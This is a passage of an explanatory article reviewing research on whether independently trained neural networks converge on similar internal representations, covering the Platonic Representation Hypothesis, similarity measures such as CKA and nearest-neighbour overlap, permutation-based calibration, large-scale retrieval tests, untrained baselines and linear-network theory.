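# When the representations of different neural networks fail to converge: the training objective, early perturbations and shared information

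## What does it mean for two networks to have the same representation?

Representational convergence is the tendency of independently trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger, perform better or train for longer. Researchers began to look for it in the mid-2010s, first among image classifiers and later between different kinds of systems, such as image and text models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized from these findings to claim that capable networks approach one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data, architecture or training task. The claim has held up for some pairs of networks but not others. Whether two networks converge seems to depend on what they learned to do, what happened early in training, how much information their data sources share and how researchers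 measure similarity.

### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The unit that produces each output is called a neuron, and its output for a given input is its activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns a photograph into 1,000 activations, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The representation of a set of inputs is the collection of these vectors, usually at one layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

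Training sets the weights. They begin at random values. A program then feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are poor by the standard of the training objective. For every weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the gradient), and it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

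$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times. The random choices along the way, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, follow from one number, the random seed. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights, often at almost the same accuracy.

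The training objective determines what counts as a low loss. Objectives vary more among vision models than among language models, most of which learn to predict missing or upcoming words. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) sorts vision objectives into three families. Supervised training teaches the network to predict the category that a person assigned to each image. In self-supervised training, the network learns without labels, either by filling in hidden parts of an image or by giving matching vectors to two altered views of it, such as a crop and a recoloured copy. Image-text training uses captioned pictures and pulls each picture's vector towards the vector of its caption. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example of image-text training.

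### Why researchers compare relations and not neurons

The neurons in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so two networks cannot be compared by matching neurons with the same number. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no particular connection to neuron 17 in another.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most closely across a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. So the networks shared a core of features, but some rarer features learned by one network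 had no single-neuron counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suspected that networks also divide up the same content differently. For example, one might use six neurons for faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a match. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), compared whole groups of neurons and also found corresponding layers less alike than most people had expected.

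Neuroscientists had met this problem before, since nobody can say which cell in one brain corresponds to which cell in another. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a way around it. For every pair of stimuli, researchers measure the distance between the two activity patterns within one brain and record it in a table. They then make the same kind of table for a second brain or a computer model. The rows and columns of both tables are stimuli, so researchers can compare the tables entry by entry without pairing any neurons. The method also works for networks with different numbers of neurons, and for networks that take different kinds of input, provided the inputs come in pairs, such as a photograph and its caption.

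Rotating the whole cloud of points changes what every neuron does but leaves every distance the same, so a comparison of distances treats the two clouds as identical. Whether it should depends on the purpose. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformation that researchers have chosen to disregard, from reordering the neurons to any invertible linear map plus a shift. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues for disregarding rotation and uniform scaling but no broader family. It proves that a measure that disregards every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between any two representations in which the vectors of the inputs are linearly independent, which can easily happen once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. "The same representation" therefore has a fixed meaning only after someone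 decides which differences to ignore.

### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks process the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations from the first, with $n$ rows, and $Y$ the matrix from the second, and subtract from each column its mean. The product $K = XX^{\top}$ is then an $n \times n$ matrix of pairwise similarities, whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$. The second network gives $L = YY^{\top}$. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a measure for neural networks, compares the two matrices:

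$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$ when each is treated as a long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the representations differ only by rotation and uniform scaling, and 0 when no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

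Kornblith and colleagues gave the measure a sensible first test. They trained ten identical networks from different random starts and, for each layer of one, asked which layer of another was the most similar. The answer ought to be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked it 99.3% of the time, while variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older technique, managed at most 15.1%. (Those were small image networks. On Transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the methods passed.)

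Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is cruder and easier to picture. For each input $i$, list the $k$ other inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in network A, and call this set $S_A(i)$. Do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

In a toy example with five inputs and $k = 2$, two networks each have a single neuron in the chosen layer, so each network maps every input to a point on a line.

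| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | shark, cat | 1 of 2 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| trout | 7 | 9 | cat, shark | shark, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| shark | 12 | 6 | trout, cat | wolf, trout | 1 of 2 |

The shares are 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average is 0.7. That sounds high, but with so few inputs two unrelated networks would also agree often. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. Linear CKA for the same toy networks comes to 0.48. (With one neuron each, it is just the squared correlation between the two columns of positions.)

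CKA depends on the similarity of every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones, whereas the overlap depends only on which inputs are close, not on how close they are or in what order. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to the overlap because, they argued, the exact similarity between, for instance, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. That is a fair reason, but the best-known evidence for convergence still rests on a measure chosen after another had shown little. Gröger and colleagues have since found that raw scores can rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated.

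### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hold that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Their hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the objects outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the world that produced them is outside the cave. The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that strong networks come to represent things alike, which an earlier paper called the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. The second is that they come to share a model of the world behind the data, rather than some quirk of the data or of current engineering.

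As their first evidence, they scored 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result. They then measured the overlap between models on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more than models that solved few. However, 60 of the 78 were networks of one design family (ResNets) trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls views of one image together and pushes different images apart. Many of these were trained on synthetic images. Competence therefore varied together with training data and architecture, and we cannot separate their effects using the plot alone.

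The comparison between vision and language is more striking. Huh and colleagues fed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, computed the overlap for every pairing of layers and kept the highest value. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods of captions resembled a vision model's neighbourhoods of pictures, even though none of the language models had processed an image. The relation was roughly linear. CLIP, which is trained with captions, scored higher than the other vision models, and its score fell after further training on image classification. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four authors, was unpersuaded. He pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the captions and pictures in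 that collection carry very similar information by design, and that most things in the world do not translate so neatly.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is task generality. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer of them work for a hundred tasks than for ten, and networks that must do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists for an objective, small networks may be unable to express it and will settle on different approximations, while large ones can get close to it wherever they start. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens with size.

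These pressures are plausible, but Huh and colleagues argue for them from general considerations and earlier findings, without an experiment that varies one and holds the others fixed. Even if the set of solutions shrinks, it need not shrink to one. The argument from capacity covers networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima, which is much disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but doubts that the models and their capacity alone can explain it, because a representation also depends on the inputs.

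Huh and colleagues sketch mathematically what representations would converge to in an idealised world of discrete events. Each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as pixels or words, and no two events produce the same observation. Under that assumption, the statistics of which things occur together are identical in every medium, and certain contrastive learners will arrive at the same pairwise similarities from any of them. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which implies that one could in principle recover an exact photograph from its caption. Real captions leave out nearly everything in the photograph.

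Huh and colleagues say as much. No description conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse, they write, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version for such cases, in which the information that two sources share, together with the capacity of each model, sets a ceiling on how far the representations can agree. They concede other limits as well:

- Robotics has not shown the convergence that vision and language have.
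- A system built for one narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, may do best with shortcuts that no other system needs.
- Researchers like to build systems that resemble people, and designs that suit the available chips win out, so some of the similarity may come from the research community and not from the world.

The highest overlap between vision and language was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance for 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours is about 0.01, so the overlap is probably not just chance, even allowing for the choice of the best layers. But on average more than eight of an input's ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

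Philosophers have criticized the word "Platonic". In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish the modest claim that models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations from the strong claim that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. They argue that similarity scores cannot establish the strong claim, because even when two networks arrange their inputs alike, that does not settle what any internal state represents. For example, a pattern that appears for dogs and also for horses in bad light could represent dogs, or it could represent dogs-or-dim-horses. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that what plays the part of Plato's forms is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

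### Why convergence matters

Much of the interest in this question is practical. Interpretability researchers put a lot of work into finding out what the activations of a single network mean, and they have to repeat it for each new network. If the next network has nearly the same representation, a tool built for the first might work on it after a simple conversion. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have already translated the internal vectors for sentences from one language model to another. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists such interoperability among the main benefits of shared structure.

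Another use is model merging, which combines separately trained networks into one that keeps some of the abilities of each. Averaging the weights directly tends to fail because the neurons are in different orders, but Lu and colleagues describe work that first aligns the features of the two networks and then merges the networks without retraining. Merging is a stricter test than similarity of representations because the weights must also be compatible.

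The most contested argument concerns the alignment of AI with human values, which is different from representational alignment, the field's term for similarity between representations. Some AI safety researchers hope that any capable system will settle on roughly the concepts people use. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, for example, holds that the physical world favours certain summaries and that many kinds of mind would find them. If so, people could look for a recognisable concept of human welfare inside a powerful model and build on it, instead of having to decipher unfamiliar concepts. Critics reply that today's models all learn from data that people selected and recorded with instruments that people designed, so agreement among them is weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways. Landau and Keren's objection applies here too, because safety researchers would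 need to know what an internal state stands for and how the model uses it. A model may also have an accurate concept of what people value without acting on it.

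## How much of the reported convergence survives stricter measurement?

The case for convergence rests on similarity scores, which mean little unless we know how unrelated networks would score. Gröger and colleagues found that scores are higher for larger networks even when the networks are unrelated, which is the same pattern that researchers had taken for convergence. They traced this to wider layers, which raise CKA scores, and to having more layers, which raises the score when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers.

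### Chance scores grow with width and depth

Two networks can have a high CKA even if each independently assigns a random vector to every input. When their layers have far more neurons than there are inputs, almost all the vectors within each network are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each network's table of pairwise similarities then has large numbers on the diagonal and tiny ones elsewhere. CKA is high because it compares these two tables, which are almost the same.

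For $n$ inputs and layers of $d$ neurons, Gröger and colleagues show that the chance score is of order $d/n$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the pairs, where $K$ and $L$ are again the two tables of similarities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{p_K\,p_L}}{n-1},\qquad p_K = \frac{\left(\sum_i K_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}$$

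The quantity $p_K$ is the effective dimension of a representation. It equals 50 if the vectors spread evenly over 50 directions, however many neurons the layer has. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.05 on average if each has effective dimension 50, and about 0.49 if each has effective dimension 500.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance score of $k/(n-1)$ is the same at any width.

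Depth affects both measures. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they commonly keep the highest score over all pairings, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two of 48 layers give 2,304. The best of 2,304 lucky draws tends to beat the best of 144. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ comparisons is at most

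$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. This grows slowly, and neighbouring layers are so similar that they hardly count as separate draws. Still, when Gröger and colleagues built "networks" out of pure noise, the highest CKA was clearly greater with 128 layers than with 2. Deep networks also tend to be wide, so the two effects add up.

### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which they call null calibration. For image and text models it works like this:

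1. Choose the measure, the layers and the summary, such as the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Compute the summary for the true pairing of pictures and captions.
3. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture now goes with a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model, and compute the whole summary again, including the search for the best layers.
4. Repeat this, for instance 200 times.
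5. Sort the 201 results and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated networks will exceed it at most 5% of the time.
6. Rescale the true score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20 after calibration. Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the representations and keeps the internal arrangement of each. Recomputing the maximum in every round of shuffling is essential, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still inflates the result.

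They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions from the original study. Before calibration, CKA rose with the performance of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration cut that to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud of points onto the other and measures the misfit, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment at all after calibration, so the networks seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. (A correlation of 0.45 is weaker, but it is hardly nothing.)

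*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a different explanation for the effect of width. More dimensions let a network encode separate attributes in nearly perpendicular directions, so the attributes interfere less and the similarity of two inputs depends more cleanly on how many attributes they share. Two networks could agree on those attributes, and therefore on which inputs are neighbours, but weight them differently and so disagree on distances. This may well be true, but similarity of this kind depends on the correct pairing of inputs, so it should survive the shuffling test. The explanation therefore fits a trend that remains after calibration better than one that calibration removes.

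### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

Neighbour overlap had passed the test, but only on about a thousand pairs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured it on far larger collections. Their co-author Efros had already voiced doubts about the original evidence. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million captioned pictures from the web. The vision model was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and the language model was OpenLlama with 3 billion weights.

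When the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k = 1$. These scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbours among 15 million is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that exceeding chance is not the relevant test, because two identical representations would agree at any collection size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections.

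The same $k$ becomes a harder test as the collection grows because each model has closer neighbours to choose from. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, and the nearest caption may describe a vehicle too, because there is no closer match for either model to find. Among millions of pictures, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they no longer match. In line with this explanation, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 among 1,024 pictures to 0.91 among a million.

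When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to one hundredth of the collection's size, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. Among a million pairs, the link between overlap and the strength of the language model disappeared at $k = 10$ but came back at $k = 10{,}000$. They conclude that the neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis were never strictly local, since ten out of 1,024 already amounts to a broad category. They summarise the evidence as showing "shared coarse semantics, not shared representations".

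*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) provides some independent support for this. It grouped inputs into clusters and found much stronger alignment between vision and language across the cluster centres than inside the clusters. Koepke and colleagues' follow-up on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, supports it less clearly. They ranked all the distances between pictures and correlated the rankings of two models. Across all the pictures, vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement found between two vision models. The figure was 77–85% inside single classes and about 84% for the class centres. If only the coarse structure were shared, agreement inside the classes should have been the weakest of the three.

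They also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend, using 55 models and the original 1,024 pairs. The trend partly continues on two older language benchmarks but not on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where alignment with DINOv2 levels off. The captions may be one reason for the leveling off, since *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds the trend again in newer models when the captions are detailed and clean.

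### Are distances the real dividing line?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that moving from neighbour overlap to CKA changes both the scale, from local to global, and whether exact distances count. To separate the two, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, which gives a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. A representation's minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree on $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two representations have in common.

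Across the same 204 pairs, tree overlap stayed above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then counted each shared neighbour or link only to the extent that the two networks also agreed on its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{t}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D_X(i,j)$ and $\tilde D_Y(i,j)$ are the distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances to a common range, and $t$ sets the tolerance. At $t = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to about 0.39. The local score fell to 39% of its original value at this setting, and the global score fell to 35%. At $t = 0.01$ both fell below 6%. Some decline is automatic, because stricter weights can only lower a score. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which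 is more telling. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs, both local and global, and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues try to fit these findings into one scheme. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

| What two networks must share | A measure that depends on it |
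|---|---|
| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Rank correlation of distances |
| All distances, up to one scale factor | CKA |
| All distances exactly | None needed: this is what the idealised networks of the original hypothesis share |

Agreement on spanning trees is also weaker than agreement on the order of all distances. It can't be ranked against agreement on neighbour sets, because neither the tree nor the neighbour sets determine the other. The original hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement in this ranking, but the evidence for it shows only the weakest. Two networks can pass one test and fail a stronger one, so several of the published conclusions are compatible.

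Shi and colleagues also used the scheme to raise specific doubts about each of the three studies. The trees that You and colleagues compared are minimum spanning trees, which always link each input to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links in the vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues examined. The remaining links matched more often than chance but were not shown to match more often as models grew larger. Tree overlap is therefore rather weak evidence of global convergence.

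They attribute the collapse on large collections at least partly to the finer scale of the test. When they enlarged a collection of captioned pictures from 256 to 16,384 in their experiment, the median overlap at $k = 10$ between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the overlap barely changed between small language models that differed only in their random seed, and it fell much more slowly between vision models. So a finer test does not necessarily lower the score. Pairs of vision and language models did worse on it than the other pairs, which is close to what Koepke and colleagues had argued.

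Their most serious doubt concerns the loss of the CKA trend. The threshold in null calibration tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that produced the best match. Suppose two small networks score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, and a rise has turned into a fall. (These numbers are invented, but the effect is real.) Shi and colleagues measured the trend as a rank correlation between score and model size, which is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall:

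| Language model family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and that seems right. The result does not establish the stronger claim, because two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. It also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. The original study clipped extreme values and then scaled every vector to length one. With that treatment, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92, even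 though neighbour overlap has been the most robust measure so far.

There was one more way to save global agreement. Two networks might order all distances identically while one of them stretches the long ones, which would lower CKA without any deeper disagreement. Shi and colleagues checked 136 vision–language pairs and found that such stretching explained almost none of the mismatch that a simple linear rescaling had left. The networks really do order many distances differently. (They also prove, for simplified models, that the training procedure and the objective affect which of these criteria independent runs will meet.)

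### Comparing what changes the output

All of these studies compare the activations that inputs produce. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare something else, namely which changes inside a network would alter its output. They take a layer and compute how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in the chosen layer rises slightly. The resulting table, averaged over many texts, is the Jacobian $J$. Every word $t$ also has an output vector $u_t$, which the network uses to score that word as a possible continuation. The product

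$$v_t = J^{\top}u_t$$

is the direction in the chosen layer that most increases the network's tendency to produce the word. Two networks can then be compared by how they arrange the same words, using a version of CKA that corrects for the diagonal effect and averages zero for unrelated networks.

For 23 language models from five families, agreement between families rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in the late ones, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. It also grew with model size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off. This is fairly good evidence that language models share more than neighbourhoods. However, agreement was already 0.64 for the output vectors alone and 0.57 for networks with trained output vectors but random weights in between, so the learned layers account for only about 0.2 of the score.

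Murphy and Brostow also tested whether the similarity has practical effects. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from the first model to the second. Adding a mapped vector to the second model's activations shifted its predictions much as the model's own vector did, and the rotation was 92% as effective as the best unrestricted linear map. Between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text, the transfer worked in both directions, but the mapped vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

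DINOv2 and its successor did not align with language models when compared by how their internal states affect the output. They scored below a control with random layers (0.140 against 0.174 on neighbour overlap). DINOv2's activations do share neighbourhoods with those of language models, so two networks can look convergent in how they arrange inputs even when they look unrelated on this measure.

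### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows what unrelated representations would score. Measuring how much similarity comes from training requires a comparison with networks of the same design that have random weights. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and built untrained versions of 14 of them. The untrained networks were more similar to one another than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, and neighbour overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that language models start out alike because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar.

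The width effect could explain part of the CKA between untrained networks, since 800 inputs are few for layers with thousands of neurons. But it cannot explain the neighbour overlap, whose chance level is below 0.01. More likely, random weights scramble the coordinates of the inputs but roughly preserve which inputs are similar. Two untrained networks given the same problems can then agree because the problems differ in length, wording and format. Null calibration would not remove this similarity, because the similarity depends on giving both networks the same inputs.

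Measured similarity also depends on which layers are compared. In the same study, trained models scored 0.875 in the layers before a probe could detect whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The earlier layers are about as similar as those of untrained networks, and most of the divergence comes late. Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. High similarity therefore doesn't reliably indicate that models share an accurate picture of the world.

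Other studies give conflicting results for the untrained baseline. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared one pair of language models on a small set of words and found an even larger reversal in CKA, which fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.014 after. But neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. He attributes the difference between the measures to a few neurons with enormous activations, which dominate CKA in trained models but affect neighbour rankings less. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a study of encoders trained without labels, trained networks scored 30 to 100 times higher than untrained ones on both measures used.

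The similarity between untrained networks varies with the design, the inputs, the layer and the measure, so there is no general figure for it. Researchers cannot simply subtract it from the trained score, because training may replace similarity inherited from the inputs with learned similarity, and the total can fall even as the learned part grows. Usama and Chang's baseline does show that a high CKA between trained language models is not, by itself, evidence that training made them converge.

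### What a negative result must specify

"These networks failed to converge" could mean that their similarity is low, that it does not rise with size or training, or that it rises on one measure and not on another. Before the phrase has a definite meaning, a study needs to report at least the following:

- Which relation it compared (neighbours, the order of distances or the distances themselves), and how it prepared the activations.
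- The number of inputs $n$ and, for neighbour measures, both $k$ and $k/n$. Shi and colleagues found that scores for $k = 10$ and $k = 100$ nearly coincided at the same $k/n$, while scores for $k = 1$ differed by up to 19%.
- Which layers it used, and whether it fixed them beforehand or searched for the best match. If it searched, the chance score must include the search.
- The scores of shuffled pairs and of untrained networks, since they correct for different things.
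- A realistic upper reference, such as two models of the same kind.
- For a claim about a trend, how many model sizes it covers and how uncertain the slope is.

Whether an overlap counts as low can depend heavily on the upper reference it is compared with. On two collections of captioned photographs, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* measured a neighbour overlap of just over 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models. This is far below a perfect 1, but two models of the same kind reach only about 0.5, and the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned from matched pictures and captions, score lower than 0.3. By contrast, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLlama on 15 million pictures clearly falls short even of the same-kind reference. At their best-matching layers, they share under 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, while pairs of models of the same kind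 share at least 35%.

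## When does theory say that two networks must agree, and what breaks the agreement?

Similarity scores can show that two networks differ, but not whether we should have expected them to agree. Even very simple networks can give the same output for every input while having quite different hidden layers (the layers between input and output). A theory of convergence therefore has to explain why separate training runs would arrive at the same internal solution when many others work equally well.

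### Identical outputs from different hidden layers

Linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, are the easiest to analyse. Suppose two such networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, have both learned to copy their inputs. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Below, diag(2, 1) stands for a layer that doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

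| | First layer $W_1$ | Second layer $W_2$ | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1, x_2)$ |
| Network B | diag(2, 1) | diag(½, 1) | $(2x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1, x_2)$ |

Network B doubles the first number and later halves it again. No test of the outputs could tell the two apart, but their hidden layers have a CKA of

$$\frac{2^2+1^2}{\sqrt{1^4+1^4}\,\sqrt{2^4+1^4}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{34}} \approx 0.86$$

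Stretching can also change which inputs are nearest neighbours. In A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from (0, 0). In B the distances are 2 and 1.5, so (0, 1.5) is now the closer one. A larger stretch lowers CKA further, towards 0.71 with two hidden neurons and towards 0.1 in a similar network with 100. More generally, for any invertible matrix $T$, replacing $W_1$ by $TW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2T^{-1}$ changes the hidden layer but not the output.

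In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the complete set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. If a network only has to produce the correct output on the training data, its hidden representations can take almost any form. In one demonstration, they took a network that had learned where a set of items belonged in a hierarchy and rearranged its hidden vectors into the outline of an elephant without any loss of accuracy.

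The freedom mostly disappears if the network must also keep its weights as small as possible. The table of similarities between inputs is then unique and depends only on the training data. The same is true if the network must instead minimise the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights. However, these two requirements generally lead to different tables, so two networks that solve the same task can still disagree if each meets a different requirement.

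Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder they had fitted to the initial hidden layer soon stopped working, although the network's output never changed. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. How well one hidden layer predicts another is therefore weak evidence of whether the two networks compute the same function.

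They then found that robustness to noise in the weights favours the solutions with a unique representation. If every weight in networks A and B receives independent noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error rises by about $8\sigma^2$ in A and $12.5\sigma^2$ in B, so any process that rewards this robustness would push networks towards A. Good performance on new data does not have this effect, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs, which depends only on the product $W_2W_1$.

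Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. The example shows that such representations are possible, but it doesn't show which representations ordinary training tends to produce.

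*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks found by real search processes. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and visitors chose which networks would be the parents of the next generation. One line of networks ended in a picture of a skull. For the second, Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost exactly.

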